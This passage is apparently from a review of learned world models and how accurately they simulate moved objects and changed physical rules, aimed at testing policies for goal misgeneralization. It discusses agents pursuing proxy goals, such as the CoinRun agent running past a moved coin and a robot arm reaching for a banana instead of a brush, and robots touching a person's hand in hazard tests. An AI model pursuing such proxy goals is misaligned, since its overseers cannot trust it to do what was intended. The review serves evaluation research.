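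The improvement is large, but the number of videos grew tenfold along with the number of combinations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The judges also looked for implausible videos, and a plausible video can still differ from what the simulator would have produced.

Kang and colleagues chose the six combinations so that every pair of the eight kinds of object appeared together at least once. The model therefore had examples of every two-way interaction, but it still produced implausible videos two times out of three. Seeing every pair was not enough for it to recombine the objects reliably.

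How well a world model can simulate the moved coin depends largely on how varied its training data is. If the data includes coins in many places, though never on this platform, the relevant result is the drop from 67 to 10 percent, which is encouraging. If the coin was always in the same place, the new position is outside the training range, where more data of the same kind did not help.

Two examples show the models copying the nearest training case. One model was trained only on fast balls moving left or right. When given the opening frames of a slow ball, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball right after the opening frames. The Powercells that turned into other objects in WHAM may reflect the same tendency in a much larger model.

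All these models were small and started with no knowledge of real video, so larger ones may generalize better. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) trained the video generator Wan only on rendered lamps swinging in response to an outside force. Wan then made a lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing predicted by the equation of motion, which combined a familiar motion with an unfamiliar appearance. But a model that had learned the law could still fail to make the lamp swing when it started from a single frame. According to the paper, a model can fail independently at reproducing a law, inferring the current state from one frame, and passing that state from one stretch of video to the next.

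Another reason to edit several frames is that a single frame shows where everything is but not how fast it is moving. A coin stays still, but the model has to predict the motion of the character and enemies around it without their speeds.

### Giving each object its own state

The models described so far store the whole scene in one set of codes. An object-centric world model gives each object its own state, often called a slot. An encoder divides the image among the slots, so that one might describe the character, another the coin and a third a platform. In a typical design, the dynamics model then updates every slot with the same two networks:

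$$s^i_{t+1} = f\Big(s^i_t,\; a_t,\; \sum_{j \neq i} g(s^i_t, s^j_t)\Big)$$

$s^i_t$ is the state of object $i$ and $a_t$ is the action. The network $g$ calculates how object $j$ affects object $i$, and $f$ combines these effects with the state of object $i$.

The claimed advantage of such a model is that it can rearrange familiar objects without new training. The same networks update every slot, so whatever the model learns about a coin in one place should help it in another, and adding an object requires no more parameters. The model also needs to see fewer combinations, because eight kinds of object form 70 groups of four but only 28 pairs, and a model that works pair by pair needs examples of only the pairs. Kang and colleagues' smallest training set would be a good test, since an object-centric model should do almost as well with 6 combinations as with 60 if the claim is right.

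The evidence that models can generalize to new combinations of familiar objects is stronger for drawing the objects than for predicting how they interact. Experiments by Wiedemer and colleagues and by Lachapelle and colleagues showed that composing an image from separate objects helps a network draw new combinations. Keeping a separate state for each object should also help objects persist, since the model can store a coin's state without drawing the coin in every frame.

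Giving each object a separate state prevents a model from losing or misdrawing it, but the model still has to learn what happens when two objects touch. Planning with one of Nam and colleagues' models mostly failed to pull out a peg, even though the model received every object's true position, which is better information than any encoder could provide.

The moved coin is also difficult to simulate because the coin needs its own slot. Encoders that learn without labels tend to group things that look alike or move together. In standard CoinRun levels, the coin is always near the right-hand wall and scrolls across the screen with it, so an encoder might put both in the same slot, leaving no separate coin to move.

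Second, separate states don't determine the rules. In the corridor, the model could still tie the reward to the agent's cell instead of to the coin. A designer could prevent this by making the reward depend on the distance between the agent and the coin, but that would be wrong for a finish line, where the reward does depend on the agent's location. Separate states therefore help, but only if the designer knows in advance what kind of rule applies.

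### Moved objects on a robot's table

The strongest results on moved objects come from a model without slots. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) tested a simulated robot arm on six tasks. They trained it with the objects in one arrangement, then moved both the target object and the surrounding distractors.

The system combines a general vision-language model, which understands images and text, with a world model. The vision-language model uses camera images to propose where the gripper should go, and the world model predicts a short video of the result. If the video shows a problem, such as the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, the vision-language model adjusts the target. The system then simulates several nearby positions, picks the best one, carries out the movement and starts again from new camera images.

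The world model is a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the Wan video generator. For each task, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on five demonstrations in the original arrangement and ten replays with random variations in the robot's movements. They give it actions as pictures, made by a program that calculates where the arm's joints will be and draws them as a skeleton from each camera's viewpoint. The world model then only has to predict how everything else responds. When the same joint positions were given as numbers instead, predictions of the fixed cameras' views were about 4 decibels worse on other tasks.

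The table shows success rates over 300 trials with moved objects.

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| π0.5, a leading robot policy | 1.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, a policy built on a video model | 0.0 |
| The planner without the world model | 37.7 |
| The planner with imagined corrections only | 66.0 |
| The full planner | 82.0 |

The two policies had trained on at least 40 demonstrations of each task. When the objects were moved, they often picked up the wrong one or kept closing the gripper on empty space near the target's old position. The maze policy failed in a similar way when it still went to the top right corner after the cheese had moved. The world model had also trained only on the original arrangement, but its predictions for the new one more than doubled the planner's success rate.

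However, success rates measure the world model only indirectly, because they also depend on the search procedure. When Zhang and colleagues gave a rival planner perfect predictions from the simulator itself, it succeeded only 38.3 percent of the time with 8 samples per step and 50.0 percent with 16.

A more direct test used 50 groups of possible actions from the tasks with moved objects. The vision-language model picked the best action in each group twice, once from imagined videos and once from the simulator's true results. It made the same choice both times in 90 percent of the groups, compared with 64 percent for an earlier type of world model. Agreement doesn't prove that the choice was right, since the vision-language model could make the same mistake twice. The measure also counts a switch between two almost equal actions the same as a switch from a good action to a useless one.

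In selected examples, the study's world model also correctly predicted that a mug would fall backward or to the right when the arm knocked it. The training data included small random variations in the arm's movements, but none large enough to knock a mug over. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a real robot's ten failed attempts to place a can in a basket, it could simulate successful ones. The full planner succeeded in 65 percent of 40 real trials, compared with 10 percent without the world model.

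Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that a video world model can be accurate almost everywhere and still hallucinate a single contact, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two actions.

The conditions were also easier than those of the moved-coin test. Each prediction covered only a second or two and began from real images of the rearranged table, so the model was shown the moved object and had to keep it in the scene only briefly. A tester who can rearrange the real scene could do the same by moving the object, taking a picture and having the world model simulate the policy's next movements from it. Running π0.5 inside this world model would show whether the gripper closes on empty space there too.

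## Unseen rules and physical parameters

A picture can show where objects are, such as a mug on a rearranged table, but it may not show the rules of the scene. A CoinRun screenshot can't show whether the wall at the end is solid, whether the jump button works or how strong gravity is. A world model that starts a rollout from this screenshot has to be given the rules by a person, infer them from recent observations, or use the rules it learned in training.

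When a model has to fill in unknown rules, it will favor those that were common in its training data, as it does with the hidden parts of a layout. It can simulate a rule that never occurred in that data only if it can build the rule from familiar parts.

### Supplying the rule as a number

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, gave DreamerV3 a context variable $\theta$ as an extra input. The recurrent network receives it at every step,

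$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta),$$

and so do the output heads, the policy and the critic. The model therefore doesn't have to keep the value in its memory, and a tester can change it in the middle of a rollout.

One of their tasks was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The pole's length varied from 0.35 to 0.75 in training. The test lengths outside this range were 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 1.0. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as one trained for that pole length, and 0 means it performed the same as random actions. The table gives the results for agents that learned from images.

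| Training | Lengths inside the range | Lengths outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Varied poles, length supplied to the whole model | 1.000 | 0.374 |
| Varied poles, length supplied only with each observation | 1.000 | 0.210 |
| Varied poles, length not supplied | 1.000 | 0.169 |
| One pole length | 0.677 | 0.059 |

Supplying the length more than doubled the score outside the range, but the score was still low. When the agents received positions and speeds as numbers instead of images, all four scored at least 0.987 outside the range, so the difficulty seems to come from the images rather than the physics.

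Gravity is a better example of a hidden rule because no single image shows it. It ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in the tests. In CartPole, an agent trained from images at a single gravity still scored 0.938 outside the training range, so the task hardly requires knowing gravity. Gravity mattered more for a simulated two-legged walker. The agent trained from images at one gravity scored 0.546 outside the range, and training on varied gravity raised this to 0.708. Also giving the agent the gravity value raised the score only to 0.710.

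As with the drone, fresh observations at every step may have made up for a poor world model. Prasanna and colleagues also examined images generated by the models. They encoded a picture of one pole, supplied a different length and decoded the result. The model that received the length throughout produced images that matched the new length more closely than the model that received it only with each observation. When the supplied length exceeded any in training, the first model added some pixels to the top of the longest pole from training, while the second drew that pole unchanged. A tester would change a context variable in much the same way, but these are selected pictures, and the study doesn't measure how accurate a rollout is after such a change.

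### Supplying the rule in words

Numbers work well for rules that vary along a scale, but other rules are easier to describe in words. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses Messenger, a game on a 10-by-10 grid in which the player fetches a message and delivers it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Three characters, such as a ferry, a plane and a mage, fill these roles, and each one chases the player, flees or stands still. The grid shows where the ferry is but not whether it is the enemy, so each game comes with a manual that describes each character's role and movement in one sentence.

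The researchers trained several world models on 100,000 recorded games. In the hardest test, the three characters had never appeared together, and each had a new role, a new movement or both. The models predicted whole games from the starting position and a list of actions. The table shows how often the models were right when they predicted a reward or the end of a game.

| World model | Predicted rewards that were correct (%) | Predicted endings that were correct (%) |
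|---|---|---|
| No manual | 15 | 28 |
| Standard Transformer with the manual | 50 | 62 |
| Model that matches sentences to characters | 70 | 71 |
| Model given a perfect reading of the manual | 77 | 79 |

Without the manual, the model relied on coincidences in its training data. In one game, it mistook a whale carrying the message for the enemy. The standard Transformer did well in some training runs and as badly as the model without a manual in others. The matching model was more reliable because it is built to find the sentence about a character, pick out the words for that character's role and movement, and add them to the character's code.

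A tester could give such a model the rule "touching the coin does not end the episode" instead of looking for data that shows it. But the model would need training games in which that rule varied and the manual described it. The tests in Messenger covered only new combinations of roles and movements that had all appeared in training. The models also received each character's identity and position directly rather than as images, and the best practical one still got three in ten of its predicted rewards wrong.

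Zhang and colleagues also simulated a use similar to the proposed test. Before an agent is allowed to act in a new environment, it runs its plan in the world model and shows the result to a person, who can correct the agent's actions or describe how the environment works. In the hardest setting, agents whose world model could use such descriptions earned three to four times as much reward as agents whose world model could not.

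### Inferring the rule from recent experience

Often nobody knows the right number or description. A robot on an icy floor doesn't receive a friction coefficient, but it can notice that its feet slip. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, added this ability to DreamerV3. Their system, DALI, has a separate network $g$ that turns the last $K$ steps of observations and actions into a short code for the rules:

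$$\hat\theta_t = g(o_{t-K:t},\, a_{t-K:t-1})$$

A second network $u$ has to predict the next observation from the current observation, the action and this code. Training both networks together reduces the error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| o_{t+1} - u(o_t, a_t, \hat\theta_t) \big\|^2.$$

The same arm swing moves a ball differently under strong and weak gravity, so the networks can reduce this error by putting information about gravity into the code. The version that works best on the ball task below also trains the code and DreamerV3's image code to be predictable from each other. The world model then receives the inferred code along with each observation.

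In the Ball-in-Cup task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and the string's length from 0.15 to 0.45 meters. The tests went down to 0.98 and up to 19.6 for gravity, and down to 0.03 and up to 0.6 for the string. For small swings, the time the ball takes to go across and back is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

where $L$ is the string's length and $g$ is gravity. With a 0.3-meter string, $T$ lies between 0.90 and 1.55 seconds across the training range of gravity, but it is 3.5 seconds at the lowest test value. Suppose that a model falls back on the weakest gravity in its training data. By the time the real ball first reaches the far side, the simulated ball will have gone across, come back and started again.

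All the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the training range. The next table shows their scores outside it.

| Information about gravity and string length | Learning from positions and speeds | Learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred by DALI | 0.372 | 0.273 |
| True values supplied to the whole model | 0.278 | 0.242 |
| True values supplied only with each observation | 0.227 | 0.187 |
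| None | 0.198 | 0.139 |

Surprisingly, DALI did better than the models that received the true values. Röder and colleagues suggest that those models overfit to the values in their training data. But a model with the true values did slightly better on the walker when learning from images. In Ball-in-Cup, every method lost more than half its score outside the training range. Kang and colleagues' video models similarly failed on balls of unfamiliar size or speed.

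To see what the code contained, Röder and colleagues changed its eight numbers one at a time and compared the imagined rollouts. Changing the most influential number made the ball swing faster and shortened the string. This may be because, according to the formula, the timing of a swing depends only on the ratio $L/g$, so a model can predict much of the motion from a single number that combines the two. But a tester could not use that number to change gravity alone.

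Inferring the new rule also requires some real experience under it. An imagined rollout can't supply that experience, because the model predicts every step using its current estimate of the rule. If that estimate is wrong, the rollout will be consistent with the wrong rule. So the policy's rollout would have to start from a real recording of the changed environment. The recorded actions also have to reveal the rule's effects, since a ball hanging motionless looks the same under any gravity.

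### A new rule for a row of cells

Gravity at 19.6 is still gravity. Pan (2026), in *TAPE*, tested agents on rules that differ in kind. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update at once. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors:

$$x_i' = \theta\big[x_{i-1},\, x_i,\, x_{i+1}\big]$$

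Three cells can take eight patterns, so a rule $\theta$ is a table of eight entries, and there are 256 possible rules. The agent has to turn the whole row to 0 within 32 steps. The rule stays the same during an episode but changes between episodes. The agent never receives the rule and can identify it only from how the cells change, because the row looks the same under every rule. Pan trained agents on some of the rules and tested them on 30 others.

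A world model in the style of DreamerV3 had an average one-step error of 0.12 on training rules and 0.15 on new ones. Its error grew about fourfold by the sixteenth step of a rollout. The agent reached the goal in 3.6 percent of episodes under new rules, while a planner that used the true rules reached it in 18.7 percent.

A small difference in one-step error can have a large effect because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose that the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ at each step and that the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most $\lambda$. After $n$ steps, the total error is at most

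$$\epsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{n-1}).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off, but if it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Both cases occur in the row of cells. Under a rule that turns everything to 0, an error disappears at the next step. Under a chaotic rule, a single wrong cell can affect three cells after one step, five after two and the entire row after 16.

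A plan also fails if a single cell is wrong at the end. If 0.12 and 0.15 were the chances of getting a whole step wrong, a model would predict all 16 steps correctly 13 percent of the time in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

However, the new rules explain only a small part of the gap between 3.6 and 18.7 percent, because the same agent reached the goal in only 6.2 percent of episodes under its training rules. Agents without a world model lost about as many percentage points on the new rules, so the results don't show that compounding errors in imagination caused the drop. The test rules were also hard. Of the 30 rules, 22 were chaotic, and in a smaller check, the planner with the true rules failed in all 22 of its episodes under chaotic rules. A more thorough search could score above 18.7 percent, since the planner tried only 512 random action sequences at each step and looked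 only eight steps ahead.

Pan also built a program that infers the rule explicitly. It starts with a list of candidate rules and, after each observed step, lowers the weight of those that conflict with it. It favors actions that bring the row closer to the goal or help to identify the rule. It succeeded in 20.2 percent of episodes under new rules and 27.3 percent under training rules. Identifying a rule is not hard here, because a single update of a random row usually shows most of the rule's eight entries. But the program was given the information that a rule is a table of eight entries, while the neural network had to learn it.

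### Good predictions without the law

A model that isn't given the rule and has little recent evidence has to rely on what it learned in training, which may not be the real law even if the model's predictions are excellent. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter Transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

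The researchers then trained the same network a little further to output the force on each planet, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. They used a program that searches for a simple formula to describe the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\, m_1)\big),$$

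in which the distance between the planet and the sun doesn't appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds led to the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. After further training to reconstruct the board, one model often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training required.

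These experiments don't test what happens to the predicted orbits when gravity changes. They suggest that even an accurate model may have no internal value for the strength of gravity that a tester could find and adjust.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network's design caused the original model's failure. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Like GameNGen's developers, they also added noise to the past inputs during training. Without it, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off. When the network received 100 past positions, its internal activations matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, so the network seems to have fitted a curve and continued it. With only two past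 positions, the activations matched the force instead, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law gives the next one approximately as

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that computes forces will cope better with situations far outside its training data, but they don't test this. A match with internal activations also doesn't prove that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

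$GM$ had the same value in all of Liu and colleagues' data, so the network could treat it as a constant. Two positions give the planet's speed but not its acceleration, so the network would need a third to tell that the sun had become heavier. The short history that led the network to represent forces therefore also prevents it from detecting a change in their strength. The model with 100 positions made more accurate long predictions too, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant choosing the curve-fitter.

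### Rules written as programs

In an ordinary computer game, a programmer can read a rule in the source code and change it. Some learned world models also allow this because they are code that a language model writes from recordings of the environment.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combine hundreds of small programs that each cover one rule. One program might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 when the player is on a platform and the action is "left". Another might make the player die on touching a skull. Each program $i$ becomes a probability distribution over the next observation, and the world model multiplies these together:

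$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})^{w_i}$$

If a program doesn't set a property of an object, it assigns equal probability to every value of that property and so has no effect on the property. The system fits the weights $w_i$ to the recordings and deletes programs whose weight is too low.

A recording of less than a minute was enough to start learning programs that model the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers then rearranged both games, for example by adding ladders and enemies to Montezuma's Revenge and changing its map. A planner using the learned programs collected the key in both the original and rearranged versions of Montezuma's Revenge, while none of the other methods collected it in either. The planner lost by about 12 points in the original Pong and by about 14 in a version with three balls and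 three opponents. These variants changed the arrangement of objects but not the rules, so they don't show how well the model works after someone edits a rule.

A program should still be much easier to edit than a neural network. In the ten-cell corridor, the recordings did not show whether touching the coin or reaching cell 10 ends the episode. A program has to contain one condition or the other, so a tester can find it, change it and run the policy under both. But this works only if the program contains the rule or parameter the tester wants to change. In Montezuma's Revenge, Piriyakulkij and colleagues predict a generic downward path instead of modeling exactly how the player lands. A program that makes the player fall at a fixed speed has no gravity parameter to edit.

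Their world model predicts the positions and speeds of objects but not what the screen looks like, so a policy trained on screen images can't run in it unless someone adds a program to draw those images. The model also depends on a separate object detector, which the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game, so they tested only two games.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Its system, Pinductor, starts from ten recorded episodes and a written description of the task. A language model writes programs for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. The system then runs many guesses about the hidden state through these programs, compares the predicted observations with the recorded ones, and returns the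 worst mismatches to the language model for correction. After three more episodes of its own, Pinductor did about as well on most tasks as a DreamerV3 agent that had played a thousand episodes.

Pinductor needs a fixed list of the kinds of objects and properties that can occur. It did poorly in preliminary tests on CartPole, where some of its programs contained sensible equations of motion but apparently the wrong numbers. It also did worse when Six and colleagues withheld information about what the things in the environment mean, so it relies heavily on the language model's prior knowledge. That may be a disadvantage when simulating a rule that departs from common sense.

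A world model written as code can also get a rule wrong if the recordings don't show it. In one task, the agent moves a gripper along a row of stacked blocks. The recordings didn't show what happens when the gripper reaches the end of the row, and further play didn't reliably correct the programs that got this wrong. When Six and colleagues sent the language model the same request 50 times, it returned an exactly correct program for this task only 36 percent of the time.

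Pinductor looks for situations in which its candidate programs predict different outcomes and points them out to the language model. A tester could run the policy in several candidate programs and note where its paths first diverge. Taking a few steps in the real environment at that point would help identify the correct rule.

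## How well simulated outcomes match real ones for a policy

The direct way to check a simulated test is to run the same policy in the world model and the real environment, then compare the results. Most of these comparisons come from robotics, where real trials are slow. One evaluation of the robot policy OpenVLA took 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human work, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GigaWorld-1*.

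### Correct rankings and correct success rates

Suppose that $n$ policies have real success rates $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and that the world model predicts $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_n$. Researchers mostly use two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(\hat R_i - \bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat R_i - \bar{\hat R})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. It equals 1 if the predicted rates rise in a perfectly straight line with the real ones, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

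The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in the order of the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat R_i < \hat R_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst such mistake for each policy, measured by the gap between the two real success rates, and averages these gaps over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

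For example, take three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The model correctly ranks X first but reverses Y and Z, whose real rates differ by 0.1. Y and Z therefore contribute 0.1 each and X contributes nothing, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.07$. The Pearson correlation is 0.92. Both results look good, although all three predicted rates are too low. A model that predicted half of every real success rate would get a perfect score on both measures.

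A developer picking the best of several policies only needs the simulation to rank them correctly, but a tester checking whether a single policy goes for the coin needs the simulated rate to be close to the real one. If the policy ran past the coin in 90 percent of real levels but only 40 percent of simulated ones, it could still correctly rank as the worst of ten policies in simulation, but the tester would badly underestimate how often this happens.

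Both measures can also make a model look better than it is. The MMRV cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst real rates, so if all the policies succeed between 10 and 15 percent of the time, even a random order scores 0.05 or less. A correlation depends on what is being compared. Scardecchia and Yang ran three robot policies on 17 tasks inside several world models, then calculated one correlation across the tasks for each policy and another across all 51 pairs of policy and task. A correlation across tasks can be high because the model reproduces which tasks are hard and which are easy, even if it ranks the policies wrongly.

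### Edited scenes and their physical copies

The most relevant study for the moved-coin test is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of a robot's workspace, simulated what the robot would do in the edited scenes, and then rebuilt those scenes with real objects to check the simulations.

The world model is a version of the video generator Veo 2, trained further on recordings of robots doing many tasks. From a starting image and a planned sequence of robot poses, it predicts what four cameras will show: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The policies are versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls a two-armed robot. Each policy receives camera images and a written instruction and plans one second of movement. The world model generates the resulting images,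 the policy plans the next second from those, and so on for eight seconds. People then watched the videos and marked each as a success or a failure.

The researchers first used 80 combinations of scene and instruction that resembled the training data of both the policies and the world model. Some instructions were rephrased, misspelled or in another language. The world model ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

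For the new scenes, an image editor changed the view from above, and another version of Veo 2 filled in matching views for the other three cameras. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background;
- a soft toy 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction;
- a soft toy 10 to 12 inches in size, also as a distraction;
- an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, such as a blue teacup or a toy jeep, with a new instruction to match.

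Choromanski and colleagues then copied these scenes as closely as they could on a real table and ran five versions of the policy there. Including the familiar scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The physical copies let them check the simulated outcomes against real ones, which nobody could do for the forest with two doors in Genie 2 because it had no real counterpart.

The most detailed results are for Policy A, the version that had done best in the familiar scenes. The world model predicted that soft toys would reduce its performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials confirmed this, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 across the kinds of change. The predicted success rates were again too low.

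The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only four kinds of change. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7 percent of the time. The physical copies also can't match the edited pictures exactly, so some of the disagreement may come from the copies rather than the world model.

Choromanski and colleagues also compared the five versions of the policy under each kind of change. The predictions were most reliable for backgrounds and soft toys. All five versions did badly with unfamiliar objects, which left little difference between them to predict. Unfamiliar objects are the most interesting category for a goal test because they are the only one in which the policy is supposed to do something different.

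The model is known to simulate contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Errors like this could explain why the predicted success rates are too low, because a grasp that would hold in reality may slip in the simulation and count as a failure. They matter less when testing which object the robot is after, since the gripper usually heads for an object well before touching it.

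The researchers also searched for unsafe behavior by generating scenes that contained a hazard. They used a language model to keep only the scenes in which both the picture and the request are needed to determine what is safe. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed it without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved in the same way when the researchers recreated these scenes with props. These are selected examples, so they show that simulated failures can match real ones, but not how often they do.

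### The brush and the banana

Choromanski and colleagues report that in a significant portion of Policy A's failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy went for something more familiar than the object it was told to move. In one edited scene, the simulated policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

This looks a lot like the CoinRun policy running past the coin, because the arm moved competently toward the wrong object, the banana. The task in the original scene was to put the banana in the bowl, so the policy may have learned something like "do the usual task here". As long as the instruction named the banana, nobody could have distinguished that from following the instruction.

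Another possible explanation is that the policy didn't recognize the brush, or didn't know what the word meant, and fell back on the only thing it could identify. That would be a failure of understanding rather than a wrong goal. All five versions did badly with unfamiliar objects, which suggests that a lack of skill was at least part of the problem.

Removing the banana with one more edit to the picture could help separate the two explanations. If the policy then picks up the brush, it can handle a brush, and its earlier choice looks more like a preference for the familiar object. If it gropes around or does nothing, a lack of skill is the first thing to suspect. The study doesn't report such a test.

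The evidence for the banana failures also comes from watching the generated videos. Choromanski and colleagues compare success rates between the simulation and the real robot, but they don't count how often the real robot went for a familiar object in the rebuilt scenes. The real robot could have failed about as often in a different way, such as by dropping the brush. So the example isn't a confirmed case of finding goal misgeneralization with a world model, though it is probably the closest anyone has come.

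The study also doesn't clearly show that a world model can simulate something absent from its own training data. The brush, the teacup and the other objects were missing from the policy's training data, but Veo was trained on a huge general collection of videos before it was trained on robot data, and brushes and teacups are common in videos. The study therefore probably belongs in the most useful cell of the earlier two-by-two table, where the situation is new to the policy but familiar to the world model. This is encouraging for testers who have access to a broadly trained model, but it doesn't show what happens when the world model's training data also lacks anything relevant.

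### Ranking configurations by likely failure

DreamTest, the failure-finding tool from the first section, only has to rank configurations well enough for the real simulator to check the most likely failures first. Xu and colleagues tested it on three trained agents. One parks a car, one keeps a simulated humanoid upright for 300 steps, and one, called DonkeyCar, drives around a track using camera images. For each agent, they trained a Dreamer-style world model on that agent's training log.

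At every imagined step $t$, one head predicts the probability $\hat d_t$ that the episode ends there, and another predicts the probability $\hat y_t$ that such an ending is a failure. The score of a single rollout, before averaging, is

$$s = \sum_t \Big[\prod_{u<t} (1 - \hat d_u)\Big]\, \hat d_t\, \hat y_t,$$

which weights each failure prediction by the chance that the episode lasts until step $t$ and then ends.

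The researchers measured the ranking by its AUROC, the chance that it puts a failing configuration above a successful one (random guessing scores 0.5). The table compares DreamTest with the best of five simpler methods, which predict failure from the configuration without simulation.

| Test configurations | DreamTest | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, as in training | 0.82 | 0.71 |
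| Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Parking, unseen target slots | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Humanoid, as in training | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid, the 5% most unusual starting heights | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| DonkeyCar, as in training | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| DonkeyCar, the 20% most winding tracks | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the parking task, new starting positions made almost no difference, but unseen target slots made a large one. On unseen slots, the imagined rollouts were no better than a simple method that didn't use them. The unseen-slot row is the most similar to the moved coin because it changes where the goal is. The target slot did vary in training, unlike the coin's position, but the model still did poorly on slots it had no data for.

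The last row for each of the other two agents is less informative about unseen environments. Xu and colleagues selected the configurations in those rows from the extremes of a random pool, so they are rare in the kind of data the model trained on but not absent from it.

Xu and colleagues then used DreamTest to propose 50 configurations at a time and ran them in the real simulator. They counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The table gives averages over ten runs. Both learned methods used an ensemble of ten models.

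| Agent | DreamTest, best search method | DreamTest, fresh configurations only | Best rival model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 6.6 | 11.2 | under 1 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4 or fewer |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | under 1 |

(The lead over the best rival on Humanoid could be due to chance.)

These results are useful for finding failures efficiently. But a failure counted as new if, after rounding to four decimal places, it differed from every recorded failure in at least one number, and the best search method for Parking works by modifying recorded failures. That method can't be used to find goal misgeneralization, because a proxy goal earns full reward throughout training, so the log contains no failures to modify. The column for fresh configurations, where the tool ranked 3,000 random candidates, is a better guide to what a tester could expect.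 Its figure for Parking is less than half that of the best search method.

The rollouts improve the results in some environments. Scoring configurations from the same model's initial codes, without simulating an episode, gave much worse results for DonkeyCar and somewhat worse results for Parking. The results hardly changed for Humanoid, where the starting position largely determines whether the figure falls.

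DreamTest's main limitation for testing goals is that it imitates the agent's logged actions and never runs the policy itself. In familiar configurations, the imitation explained 82 percent of the variation in the agent's actions for Parking, 79 percent for Humanoid and 64 percent for DonkeyCar. The log covers the agent's whole training, so the head also learns from earlier and often worse versions of the agent. When Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the final agent, up to 10 percent of the outcomes changed. In Parking, most of the recorded failures they reran became successes.

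A head trained to imitate a policy can predict every logged action correctly and still be wrong about the policy's goal. The CoinRun log would contain thousands of episodes in which the agent runs right and gets the coin, but no evidence of what the agent would do with the coin behind it. The head's prediction for that case would be a guess, as is the world model's prediction about the coin. Running the actual policy instead of the head would remove the first guess. Xu and colleagues list this as future work.

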